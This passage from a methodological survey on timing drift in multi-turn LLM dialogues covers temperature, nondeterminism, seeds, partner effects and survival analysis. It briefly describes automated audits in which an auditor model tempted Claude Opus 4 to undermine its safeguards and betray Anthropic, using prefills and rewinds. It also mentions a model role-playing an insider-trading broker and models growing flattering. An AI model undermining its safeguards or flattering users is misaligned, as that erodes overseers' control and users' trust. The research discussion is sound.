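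Temperature also affects how easily a conversation leaves a state. In Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, the state is a loop in which GPT-2 or Pythia, two families of small, older models, repeats the same text. Let Δ be the gap between the score of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. At each token, the chance of escape is roughly $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. Over *N* tokens the chances add up to about $N e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, which reaches 1 when

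$$\tau \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln N}$$

With a constructed gap of 6, a model would need a temperature of about 1.3 to escape a loop within 100 tokens, but only 0.65 to escape within 10,000. A loop that looks permanent in a short run may therefore be temporary. Farid also found that the gap grows as the loop repeats and then levels off, so the loop becomes harder to leave, up to a point.

Larger models have similar trouble. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which pairs of agents play a bomb-disposal game, models got stuck in loops of unproductive thoughts and actions during preliminary tests at temperatures of 0.3 or below. Both examples suggest that a low temperature makes repetitive states last longer. They are weaker evidence about Mythos Preview's circular farewells, which are repetitive but coherent.

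Theory and experiment don't fully agree on how temperature affects the speed at which speakers converge. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) mathematically models a population whose members pick up each other's choices. When no option is far ahead, a small lead grows at a rate proportional to $1/\tau - 1$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Leads therefore grow at temperatures below 1, nine times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.9, and shrink at temperatures above 1, so low temperatures would speed up convergence. *Blink of an eye* (2025) reports an experiment on mathematics problems, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, that looked for short stretches of a single response in which its later course is decided. The frequency and size of these stretches changed with temperature in a different way for each of three models. Neither paper's work involves two-party dialogue, but the second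 paper's results are a reason not to assume that one rule covers all models.

### Temperature 0 and fixed seeds

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. In practice the same prompt often still produces different text between runs, even though this rule should always produce the same text. Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

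Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With double-precision numbers, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. When the batch size changes, the server may add numbers in a different order. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores each time. If two tokens are tied or nearly tied for the highest score, this difference can change which one ranks first.

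To see how often this happens, He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common full answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. At that rate, two self-interactions with long messages would usually differ before the second speaker began, although the early differences may be trivial.

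With arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This arithmetic is slower. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones also removes most of the variation between runs.

Researchers who use a commercial service usually can't change either setting. Shimao and colleagues found that committees of GPT-4.1-mini agents diverged across nominally identical reruns at temperature 0. Based on their fitted slopes, the distance between runs grew by a factor of about 1.5 from round 3 to round 20, and by a factor of about 2.5 when each agent had an assigned role. Experimenters therefore still need to repeat conversations at temperature 0. The differences between these repeats are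 not a good estimate of the variation users will see, since they partly reflect how busy the server was.

If a fixed seed works as intended, it repeats one path exactly, so 50 runs with seed 42 produce the same event turn 50 times. The standard deviation would be zero, and the effective sample size would be one. To measure variation, a researcher needs a different seed for each run, ideally from a list written down in advance. In programs that take the seed with every request, sending the same number each time also makes every message in the conversation start from the same random draws. It's safer to derive a new seed for each message from the run's seed.

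Sharing a seed does not make two conditions comparable either. A common way to sample is to lay the token probabilities end to end, draw a number between 0 and 1, and select the token where it falls. With the three words above, a draw of 0.96 selects "But" at a temperature of 0.9 and "Namaste" at 1.2. From then on the two conversations have different contexts, so the same draws are applied to different token probabilities.

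Seeds are still useful for reproducing a puzzling run, provided the arithmetic is reproducible too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws, while the scores are repeatable only if the server's arithmetic is. Reproducible arithmetic still matters above temperature 0 because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, numerical differences shift the probabilities from which the tokens are drawn. Since a rerun with the same seed can therefore differ, the transcript is the only dependable record of what happened.

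### Three-agent dialogues at five temperatures

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive temperature experiment on open-ended dialogue. Three instances of one model talk to each other in rounds, in random order. The prompt gives each instance a name and places it in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules", wording similar to Anthropic's "complete freedom". Each instance sees the recent conversation and older passages retrieved from a memory. A separate model decides who receives each message but adds nothing to the dialogue.

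In the standard condition, Kong and colleagues ran five models three times each, for 1,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.9. For the temperature experiment, they used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. They ran each combination of model and temperature three times for 200 rounds, or 60 runs in all.

Kong and colleagues divided every run into blocks of ten rounds and converted each block's text into an embedding. Within-run diversity is the distance between a block and the first block of the same run. Cross-run diversity is the average distance between blocks at the same position in different runs. Both use the cosine distance described in the previous section. They interpret low values as a sign that the conversations explore only a narrow range of meanings.

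Temperature had no simple upward or downward effect. Within runs, diversity tended to be highest at intermediate temperatures and lower at both ends. The extremes looked like this for the two models whose figures the paper gives in the text:

| | Phi-4, temp. 0 | Phi-4, temp. 2 | GPT-4-mini, temp. 0 | GPT-4-mini, temp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run diversity | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
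| Cross-run diversity | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

At the same time, the number of different words rose 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, yet by the embedding measure the models produced hardly any new meanings. The transcripts help explain this, because much of the text at temperature 2 is fragmented or nonsensical. An embedding averaged over ten rounds of nonsense is probably similar to one averaged over any other ten. Kong and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that higher temperatures reduce diversity in general.

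One of the incoherent Phi-4 excerpts comes from round 2, well inside the first block, so the baseline for measuring drift was already nonsense. With a threshold of 0.10, the distance rule would classify the average block as drifted at temperature 0 but not at temperature 2. It would be wrong to conclude that the conversations at temperature 2 were more stable. Before comparing event turns across temperatures, researchers should check that the opening messages are coherent at each temperature, or use the baseline from the normal temperature for all of them.

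Runs also differed from each other at temperature 0, and for Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini they differed more than at some higher temperatures. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the names and identifiers, which are new in every run and enter the conversation from the start. That is plausible, given how much harmless rewording affected the committees in Shimao and colleagues' study. For models reached through a commercial service, differences in batch size could also contribute. The experiment can't separate the two causes, but rerunning the conversations with the same names and identifiers would.

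Three runs per condition is few for comparing five temperatures. Some of the error bars treat the 60 blocks from three runs as independent observations, so they are probably too narrow, for the reason given above. The regressions account for this better by grouping the errors by run, or by pair of runs for cross-run diversity, although any two of the three pairs still share a run. After correction for multiple comparisons, no temperature gave significantly more diversity than the standard 0.9.

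Kong and colleagues checked how much additional runs would help. They made six runs of 200 rounds for each of the five models in the standard condition and estimated the standard error of cross-run diversity by leaving out one run at a time. They repeated the calculation for every subset of three, four or five runs.

| Model | 3 runs | 4 runs | 5 runs | 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
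| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| Phi-4 | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Average | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.033 |

Going from three runs to six halves the average standard error. If Phi-4's standard error with three runs is similar at every temperature, a difference between two temperatures has to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from noise. The drop from 0.45 to 0.02 is large enough, but a modest difference between neighbouring temperatures wouldn't be. The check gives one set of figures per model, so it doesn't show whether some temperatures need more runs than others.

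None of these measurements is an event turn. Low within-run diversity could mean that the conversation never left its starting point, or that it had already settled during the first ten rounds. Each of the three agents speaks in every round, so this first block contains at least 30 messages, which is as long as a whole conversation in Anthropic's experiments if Anthropic counted 30 messages in total. Because the first block is the baseline, the measurements can't show changes that happen within it.

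The best evidence on timing comes from a side analysis of the 1,000-round runs, in which Kong and colleagues sorted each model's blocks into clusters of similar content. Some runs moved from one cluster to another, at different points, while others stayed in one cluster throughout. The researchers scored how well the clusters matched individual runs and how well they matched stages of the conversation, with 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one. The score for runs ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across models, but the score for stages was never above 0.14. So a model's runs did not move through the same states on a common schedule.

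This suggests that timing varies widely between runs, at least for changes slow enough to show up in ten-round blocks. But the evidence comes from a single temperature, and the clusters lie close together, so a switch between them may be a smaller change than most definitions of drift require. None of the temperature experiments above recorded the turn at which a dialogue first met a criterion for drift or convergence. It is still unknown whether a higher temperature makes that turn earlier, later or only more variable between runs.

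The 60 existing transcripts may contain some of the answer. Someone could use the first few messages of each as a baseline and judge every later message against it, at all five temperatures. With three runs per condition, the result would be rough. For a constant hazard of 0.05, the standard error of the mean event turn would be about 11 turns.

### Should temperature be fixed, varied or matched?

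A study of what users will experience should use the temperature they get, along with any other sampling settings the product applies. This is the best default for a study that can test only one temperature, since most people who read that a model drifts after 20 turns will assume this describes the model as deployed. Where the provider doesn't disclose the temperature or let users set it, the researcher can leave it unset and report that.

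There's a good argument for comparing models at one fixed temperature. *GPTNT* used 0.6 for every model to avoid confusing the effects of sampling settings with differences in the abilities being tested. But equal temperatures don't guarantee equal randomness. If one model's scores are all twice as far apart as another's, it needs a temperature of 2 to produce the probabilities that the other has at 1. Default temperatures also differ between models. In *Blink of an eye*, they were 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.0 for Phi-3-7B. A comparison at 0.7 would therefore make Llama more random than its default and Phi less random.

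The same problem can appear when a developer compares two training methods on one model. Training that widens the gaps between token scores acts much like a lower temperature. If the retrained model drifts later in the conversation, its manner may be more stable, or it may be sampling unlikely tokens less often. Running both versions at two or three temperatures helps to distinguish these explanations. If a modest change of temperature in the old version reproduces the new version's event turns, the wider score gaps are the more likely explanation.

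A study that claims one model or method drifts sooner than another should compare them at several temperatures. The deployed temperature and one value on either side of it are enough to show whether the same one still drifts sooner, as long as the text stays coherent at all three. Each temperature needs its own set of runs, analysed separately, because pooling them would mix different hazards and make the turn at which drift occurs look more variable than it is at any one setting.

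In dialogues with a simulated user, researchers set one temperature for the assistant and another for the user. If they change both together, they can't tell whether the assistant has become less stable or is only responding to a more erratic user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested all nine combinations of assistant and user temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, with 20 runs for each combination and task. It measured how well and how reliably the assistant completed tasks, but the same design would work for event turns.

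## How far do the opening prompt and the partner model set the timing?

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, nearly all open-ended conversations between two instances of the model turned to the topic of consciousness, and most reached a state of "spiritual bliss" by turn 30. Only about 13% of the automated audits that assigned a task or role reached that state within 50 turns.

In these audits, another Claude model, the auditor, played the user. Anthropic had compiled 207 instructions by hand, each to investigate one behaviour or try one style of attack. The auditor's tasks included tempting Opus 4 into undermining its own safeguards, arguing it into betraying Anthropic, and talking freely with it as one AI system to another. The auditor could also write Opus 4's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), supply the first words of its replies, and rewind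 to an earlier point to try a different message.

The two figures count different events and come from conversations that differ in partner, opening and number of turns, so neither is a general drift rate for Opus 4. The audits' conversations were longer, which should have raised their rate, so at an equal number of turns the gap would probably be even wider.

Anthropic usually stopped its audits at 32 turns and ran only some of them to 100, where talk of spirituality and gratitude generally appeared. An auditor that finishes its task early may fill the remaining turns with the kind of open-ended talk that led to bliss in the self-interactions. If so, a task mainly delays the bliss state, and the 13% would rise if the audits ran longer. This is a guess, because the card gives neither the number of audits behind the 13% nor the turns at which they entered the state.

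Any overall rate is an average over the openings in the study. If opening *k* makes up a share $w_k$ of the conversations, then

$$\Pr(T \le H) = \sum_k w_k \Pr(T \le H \mid \text{opening } k)$$

In a constructed example, 10% of the openings invite free conversation and lead to bliss 95% of the time. The other 90% set a task and lead to bliss 4% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.04, or about 13%. Doubling the share of free conversations to 20% raises the overall rate to about 22% without any change to the model.

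### Kinds of conversation and simulated users

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how drift depends on what the user wants to talk about. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open models, because their method needs a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the average activations while each model behaved normally and while it played characters such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character to the ordinary assistant. A response's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual manner, without a judge having to read the text.

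Another model then played the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, the researchers wrote five user personas with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. A turn appears to be a user message and its reply.

In the coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. In the therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved much farther from the assistant along the axis. This held for all three models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. But the results are average positions at each turn, and they don't show when individual conversations drifted or how much the choice of simulated user changed the timing.

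Lu and colleagues also looked for the user messages that caused the drift. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models close to the assistant persona. Models moved away from it when the user pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked what their experience feels like, wanted text in a particular author's voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Embeddings of the latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

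Part of that high figure may come from differences between kinds of conversation. The regression appears to pool all four kinds, and the embeddings of a question about code and a disclosure of grief are easy to tell apart, so the kind alone predicts much of the position. A separate regression for each kind would show more clearly how much single messages matter.

If the latest message matters most, the partner largely controls the timing. The hazard at turn *t* is then close to the probability that the partner sends a drift-inducing message at turn *t*, and a model whose partner never sends one may never drift. The partner can also undo drift. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues first instructed Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back into the assistant's range. It then refused a question about fake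 passports in half of the reruns, after answering all the earlier unethical questions. Free self-interactions may drift so far partly because no outside user brings up a practical question.

Simulated users are an especially weak guide to the turn at which drift occurs. A model playing a distressed person will probably mention the distress within a few messages, because its instructions describe it, while a real person may mention it in the first message or take forty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may not be fully realistic and recommend a study with people. Their finding that therapy-like talk causes more drift than coding is more likely to hold for real users than their turn numbers are.

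### When two different models debate

The Assistant Axis experiments tested only one side of the conversation. Ko and Geiping measured both sides in 20-turn debates on 20 subjects, such as zoos, school uniforms and the corporate tax rate. Each debate began with a neutral remark on the subject. One side received arguments for a proposal and an instruction to believe in it, and the other received the opposite. The researchers ran debates between copies of the same model and between different models, so they could compare where a model ended up with each kind of partner.

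They took the embedding of the last response and subtracted the average embedding for the subject, so that a debate about zoos could be compared with one about taxes. For a given subject, let $s_A$ be model A's endpoint in self-interaction and $m_{A|B}$ its endpoint when it debates model B. The contraction of the pair is

$$C_{AB} = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_{A|B} - m_{B|A} \rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B \rVert}$$

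Contraction is 0% if the two models end as far apart as they do in their self-interactions, and 100% if they end in the same place. It averaged 23.6% over the 17 listed pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest contraction (68.0%), while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended about as far apart as in their self-interactions (−1.3%). Some contraction would occur even if neither model influenced the other's style, because two messages from the same conversation usually share more subject matter than messages from separate conversations.

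Contraction doesn't show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping draw a line from A's usual endpoint to B's and measure how far along it A has gone. They call this the partnerward pull on A:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means that A has not moved towards B, and a pull of 1 means that it has gone the whole way along the line. The dominance of A over B is the difference between the two pulls,

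$$\Delta_{A \succ B} = \alpha_{B|A} - \alpha_{A|B}$$

which is positive if B moves more towards A than A moves towards B.

| Model | Average pull towards its partners | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.62 |
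| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.74 |

Claude Haiku moved least. It dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51, Gemini Flash by 0.48 and Grok by 0.26, but its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it debated only GPT-4o mini. Its interval covers variation between subjects and doesn't measure how it would behave with other partners.

The pull is biased upwards, which matters for such comparisons, because the endpoint $s_A$ is both the start of A's movement and one end of the line. If A's self-interaction happened to end unusually far from B's, almost any other conversation of A's would seem to have moved towards B. Even a model completely unaffected by its partner would therefore have a pull above zero on average, and the pull would be larger if its endpoints varied a lot between runs. A second self-interaction on each subject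 would show how large this bias is, but Ko and Geiping report no such baseline for the pull.

This objection doesn't undermine the finding that Haiku dominates Gemini Flash. Haiku's endpoints are about four times as spread out as Gemini's (measured as variance across subjects), so the bias should make Gemini look like the stronger model. With GPT-4.1 nano, the bias favours the finding, because nano's endpoints are 2.7 times as spread out as GPT-4o mini's. The strong contraction suggests that these two models did move closer together, but it is less certain how much of the movement was nano's.

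Models also moved in directions that the line doesn't capture. The distance from the line, divided by the line's length, is

$$\delta^{\perp}_{A|B} = \frac{\lVert (m_{A|B} - s_A) - \alpha_{A|B}\,(s_B - s_A) \rVert}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert}$$

and averaged 0.82. That sounds like a large unexplained effect of the partner. But when Ko and Geiping replaced the mixed endpoints with self-interaction endpoints from other subjects, they still got 0.75, so most of it is ordinary variation between subjects.

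A second model, used as a judge, linked these movements to recognisable habits. In self-interaction, Haiku's share of comments about the conversation itself rose from 6.5% in turns 1 to 3 to 48% in turns 18 to 20. Its partners' share was on average 15 percentage points higher than when they talked to copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku kept questioning whether the two sides had tested their agreement, until Gemini Flash Lite began to analyse the discussion too. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini instead made their partners more flattering. Opinions did not always change with style. Grok's trajectories became similar to its opponents' while its stated position stayed apart from theirs, so measuring opinions could give a different event turn from measuring style.

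The opening only partly determined where a conversation ended. When both sides had the neutral role of discussant, the models still separated into their own regions. The subject also had an effect. If a model's attractor state erased all trace of the opening, debates on different subjects would become more alike as they went on. The spread between subjects shrank from the first turn to the last for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, by 40%, 37% and 13% respectively, but grew by 31 to 51% for GPT-4.1 nano, Grok, Haiku and Nemotron.

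All these comparisons use endpoints at a fixed turn, so they don't measure speed. Nemotron's pull of 0.59 may have been complete by turn 4 or still growing at turn 20. A model that appears resistant could hardly move or just move slowly, and a longer debate would distinguish the two. To study timing, a researcher could calculate the pull at every turn, using the self-interaction message from the same turn as the reference. The event turn would be the first turn from which the pull stays above a fixed value.

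### Splitting the event turn into parts

A statistical model can separate the influences that these experiments mix together. Let $T_{ijkr}$ be the turn at which model *i* drifts when it talks to partner *j* from opening *k* in run *r*. Then

$$T_{ijkr} = \mu + M_i + P_j + (MP)_{ij} + O_k + \varepsilon_{ijkr}$$

where μ is the overall average. The model effect $M_i$ is negative for a model that drifts early with all kinds of partners, and the partner effect $P_j$ is negative for a partner that makes other models drift early. The pair effect $(MP)_{ij}$ is whatever is special to one combination, such as two models that encourage each other's flattery. The opening effect $O_k$ shifts the event turn for every pair that starts from opening *k*. The residual ε contains what remains, mainly the variation between seeds.

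An additive model suits openings that delay drift by a fixed number of turns. If an opening is more likely to multiply the time until drift, for example by doubling it, the same equation for $\log T$ fits better. Both forms need the turn at which each conversation drifted, so conversations that stop before drifting require the methods in the next section.

Ko and Geiping's dominance figures don't concern timing, but they give an idea of how important pair effects can be. Excluding GPT-4.1 nano, the figures cover all 15 pairings of six models. Suppose each model has a single score, and the dominance in a pair is the difference between the two scores. The best-fitting scores range from 0.31 for Haiku and 0.18 for Qwen down to −0.21 for Nemotron, and they account for 84% of the variation in dominance (measured as the sum of squares).

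Noise alone doesn't explain the remaining 16%, because the typical prediction error is more than twice the standard error of the measured values. The largest error is for Gemini Flash and Grok, where Gemini was predicted to dominate by 0.04 but dominated by 0.33 (interval 0.22 to 0.44). One number per model would be a useful summary here, but it would not reliably predict the result for a particular pair.

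### Openings as a sample

Researchers usually care about the named models in a study, but rarely about its exact openings. Twenty debate subjects stand for all the subjects they could have used. It therefore makes sense to treat the opening effects as random draws from a population with variance $\sigma_O^2$, and to estimate that variance instead of the effect of each opening. The share of the total variance that lies between openings is the intraclass correlation,

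$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_O^2}{\sigma_O^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

for one model with one partner. It is 0 if the opening makes no difference and 1 if all runs from the same opening drift at the same turn.

Estimating it requires several runs per opening. In the constructed data below, one model starts three conversations from each of four openings.

| Opening | Event turns | Average | Variance within the opening |
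|---|---|---|---|
| Talk freely | 4, 9, 17 | 10 | 43 |
| Write a poem together | 6, 15, 18 | 13 | 39 |
| Discuss school uniforms | 11, 16, 27 | 18 | 67 |
| Fix a program | 14, 24, 31 | 23 | 73 |

The four averages have a variance of 32.7, but they would differ by chance even if the opening had no effect. The average variance within an opening is 55.5, so an average of three runs has a chance variance of 55.5/3, or 18.5. Subtracting this leaves 14.2 as the estimate of $\sigma_O^2$, and

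$$\rho = \frac{14.2}{14.2 + 55.5} \approx 0.20$$

This estimate is rough, because differences this large between four averages would arise nearly a quarter of the time even if the opening had no effect. The calculation requires more than one run per opening, since otherwise the effect of the opening would be indistinguishable from the effect of the seed.

An intraclass correlation depends on the set of openings as well as the model. It should be low if the openings are all phrasings of "You may act freely", because their event turns should be similar, and much higher if the list also includes coding tasks and attempted jailbreaks. Treating openings as random is also justified only if they resemble a random sample from some population. Anthropic's 207 audit instructions were hand-picked, so a confidence interval calculated from them would describe a population that nobody has defined.

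Two models can share their openings or have separate ones. In a crossed design, both models start from every opening. In a nested design, each opening belongs to only one of the models. If each model has *K* openings with *R* runs each, and an opening affects both models equally, the variance of the difference between their average event turns is

$$\text{crossed: } \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{KR} \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } 2\left(\frac{\sigma_O^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{KR}\right)$$

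The opening effect cancels out in the crossed design because it appears in both averages. With 20 openings, three runs each, and the variances from the constructed example, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 turns in the crossed design and 1.8 in the nested one. Crossing the openings requires no extra conversations, so it is usually worth doing.

The cancellation fails if openings affect the models differently. For example, one model may drift at once when prompted to talk freely but not when given a coding task, while another does the reverse. The equation then needs another term for the combination of model and opening. If that term has variance $\sigma_{MO}^2$, it adds $2\sigma_{MO}^2/K$ to the variance in both designs. Using more openings reduces this addition, but doing more runs from the same openings does not. Anthropic writes that the absolute scores from its audits depend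 on a "largely-arbitrary choice of auditor instructions", but that comparisons between models should generally remain informative. That is reasonable if $\sigma_{MO}^2$ is small, which could be checked using the models' scores for each instruction.

Many studies combine the two designs. Lu and colleagues crossed the models under test with the simulated users and the kinds of conversation, but each topic belonged to one persona and each persona to one kind of conversation. Their comparison of therapy with coding therefore rests on five personas each. If timing depends heavily on the persona, five new personas would add much more information than more topics for the existing five.

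### Separating a model from its partner

In a self-interaction, the model under test is also its own partner. The expected event turn for model A, averaged over openings, is

$$\mu + M_A + P_A + (MP)_{AA}$$

so early drift can mean that A drifts easily, that A leads its partners into drift, or that two copies of A have an unusual effect on each other. More self-interactions can't separate these explanations, because the same sum appears in every one of them. Mixed pairs can. The constructed table below gives the average event turn of the model in each row when it talks to the partner in each column.

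| | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 24 |
| Model B | 16 | 18 |

A study of self-interactions would find that model A drifts at turn 12 and model B at turn 18, and report that A drifts six turns sooner. When both models are paired with A, A drifts four turns sooner than B, but when both are paired with B, B drifts six turns sooner than A.

Averaged over both partners, A drifts at turn 18 and B at turn 17, so they are about equally prone to drift. But models that talk to A drift at turn 14 on average, compared with turn 21 for those that talk to B. When each model talks to itself, A drifts six turns earlier than B. Having A as the partner brings drift forward by seven turns, and A's slightly greater resistance delays it by one. A developer who trained A to resist drift would be working on the wrong problem, because A differs from B mainly in its effect on its partner.

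Filling all four cells takes three kinds of conversation: A with A, B with B, and A with B. The mixed conversation fills two cells if the researcher records a separate event turn for each model. These two event turns are not independent, because one model's drift may trigger the other's, so the analysis should treat each conversation as a single unit. It is also sensible to have each model speak first in half of the mixed conversations, so that an effect of speaking first isn't mistaken for a difference between the models.

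Some events, such as an exchange of circular farewells, need both participants. A conversation between A and B then has only one event turn, so the cells "A with B" and "B with A" hold the same number. These data can show that pairs containing A converge early, but not whether this is because A is easily led or because it steers its partner.

Researchers can also pair both models with the same outside partner, C. The difference between A's event turn and B's then reflects the two models and any pair effects with C. If the researchers also record when C drifts, comparing its event turns with A and with B shows which of the two has more influence on C. One partner isn't enough to generalise from, though, because the ranking might reverse with a different partner. Ko and Geiping's set-up is better in this respect because it paired each of six models with the other five.

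A fixed script removes the partner's reactions altogether. Lu and colleagues tested a method for keeping a model's activations within the assistant's range by replaying the same user messages to the model with and without the method. They found that the conversations still flowed reasonably well. Every model receives identical messages, so differences in the user's side of the conversation can't affect the comparison. However, a fixed script leaves out one of the main ways drift can grow, which is that the partner responds to an odd message with an odder one.

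When rankings reverse, which model drifts sooner overall depends on whom the models will talk to. In the constructed table, A drifts sooner on average if more than 60% of its partners behave like A, and later if fewer do. Researchers comparing models that will mostly serve people should therefore test every model with the same full panel of simulated users, who differ in what they want and how they write. They should report the event turns for each user separately so that readers who expect a different mix of users can calculate their own average.

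## What should be done with conversations that end before they converge?

Comparing event turns requires knowing the turn at which each conversation converged, but some conversations end before they converge. In a made-up example, ten conversations with the same set-up can each run for up to 30 turns. Seven converge, at turns 6, 9, 9, 12, 14, 18 and 22. One stops at turn 11 because of a server error, and two reach turn 30 without converging.

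Statisticians call the last three right-censored because the event would lie to the right of the last observation on a timeline. As Tichy (2026) notes in *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units*, the last observed time is only a lower bound on the time of the event. The event might follow immediately or much later.

A common mistake is to drop the unfinished dialogues and average the rest. This gives 12.9 turns, which is too low because the dialogues that take longest to converge are the most likely to be unfinished. A shorter horizon lowers the average further, to 10.0 if the experimenter stops at turn 15 and 8.0 at turn 10. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different averages only because one had the money to run longer dialogues.

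Recording the last observed turn as the turn of convergence is also a mistake. The average is then 16.1, and all ten dialogues appear to have converged by turn 30, although three were never observed to converge. If the models can end their own conversations, this mistake also counts every conversation they end before converging as converged.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The standard solution, published by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier in 1958, uses each dialogue for as long as it lasts. Let $n_u$ be the number of dialogues still under observation and free of the event at the start of turn *u*, and $d_u$ the number that have the event at that turn. The estimated hazard is $d_u/n_u$, and the survival function follows by multiplication:

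$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_u}{n_u}\right)$$

Only turns with an event change the estimate. For the ten dialogues, the calculation is:

| Turn | Dialogues at risk | Events | Factor | *S* after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 7 | 0 (one stops) | 1 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.35 |
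| 22 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 (two stop) | 1 | 0.23 |

The dialogue that stops at turn 11 counts as at risk at turns 6 and 9, when it is known to have had no event. From turn 12 on, it counts neither as an event nor as at risk.

Following the weight of a dialogue that stops early also shows how it affects the estimate. Each dialogue starts with a weight of 0.1. When one stops early, its weight is split equally among the six still running, which then count for about 0.117 each. The two that reach turn 30 therefore add up to 0.23 instead of 0.20. Tichy traces this interpretation to Bradley Efron and notes that a dialogue that stops before the first convergence, for example because of a server error at turn 4, leaves the estimate unchanged. This can seem odd at first, but such a dialogue gives no information about when dialogues converge.

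If every conversation runs until its event or the horizon, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at each turn equals the share of conversations that have not yet had the event. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety training for models that process images as well as text, uses this kind of design. Its event is the first turn at which a safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, falls below 2. Dialogues that are still safe after 10 turns are right-censored. A reader could reproduce its survival curves by counting the dialogues that remain event-free at each turn, unless some dialogues stopped earlier for another reason.

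If the rule requires drift to last for three turns, a 30-turn conversation without an event is right-censored at turn 28, because the experimenter can't confirm drift that starts later.

Ten dialogues give a rough curve. Greenwood's formula estimates its standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}\bigl(\hat S(t)\bigr) = \hat S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{u \le t}\frac{d_u}{n_u\,(n_u-d_u)}}$$

At turn 14 this is 0.17, so a 95% interval for the survival function runs from about 0.14 to 0.79.

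### The median and the restricted mean

The median event turn is the first turn at which *S* is 0.5 or lower, which is turn 14 here. A simple 95% interval for it contains every turn at which *S* is within about two standard errors of 0.5. The interval begins at turn 9 and has no upper limit within the horizon.

If more than half of the conversations have not converged by the horizon, the median convergence time cannot be determined from the data. With a horizon of 13, the constructed curve would end at 0.58, and the correct report would be that the median is later than turn 13. Reporting the median of only the conversations that converged (turn 9) would repeat the mistake of dropping the unfinished ones.

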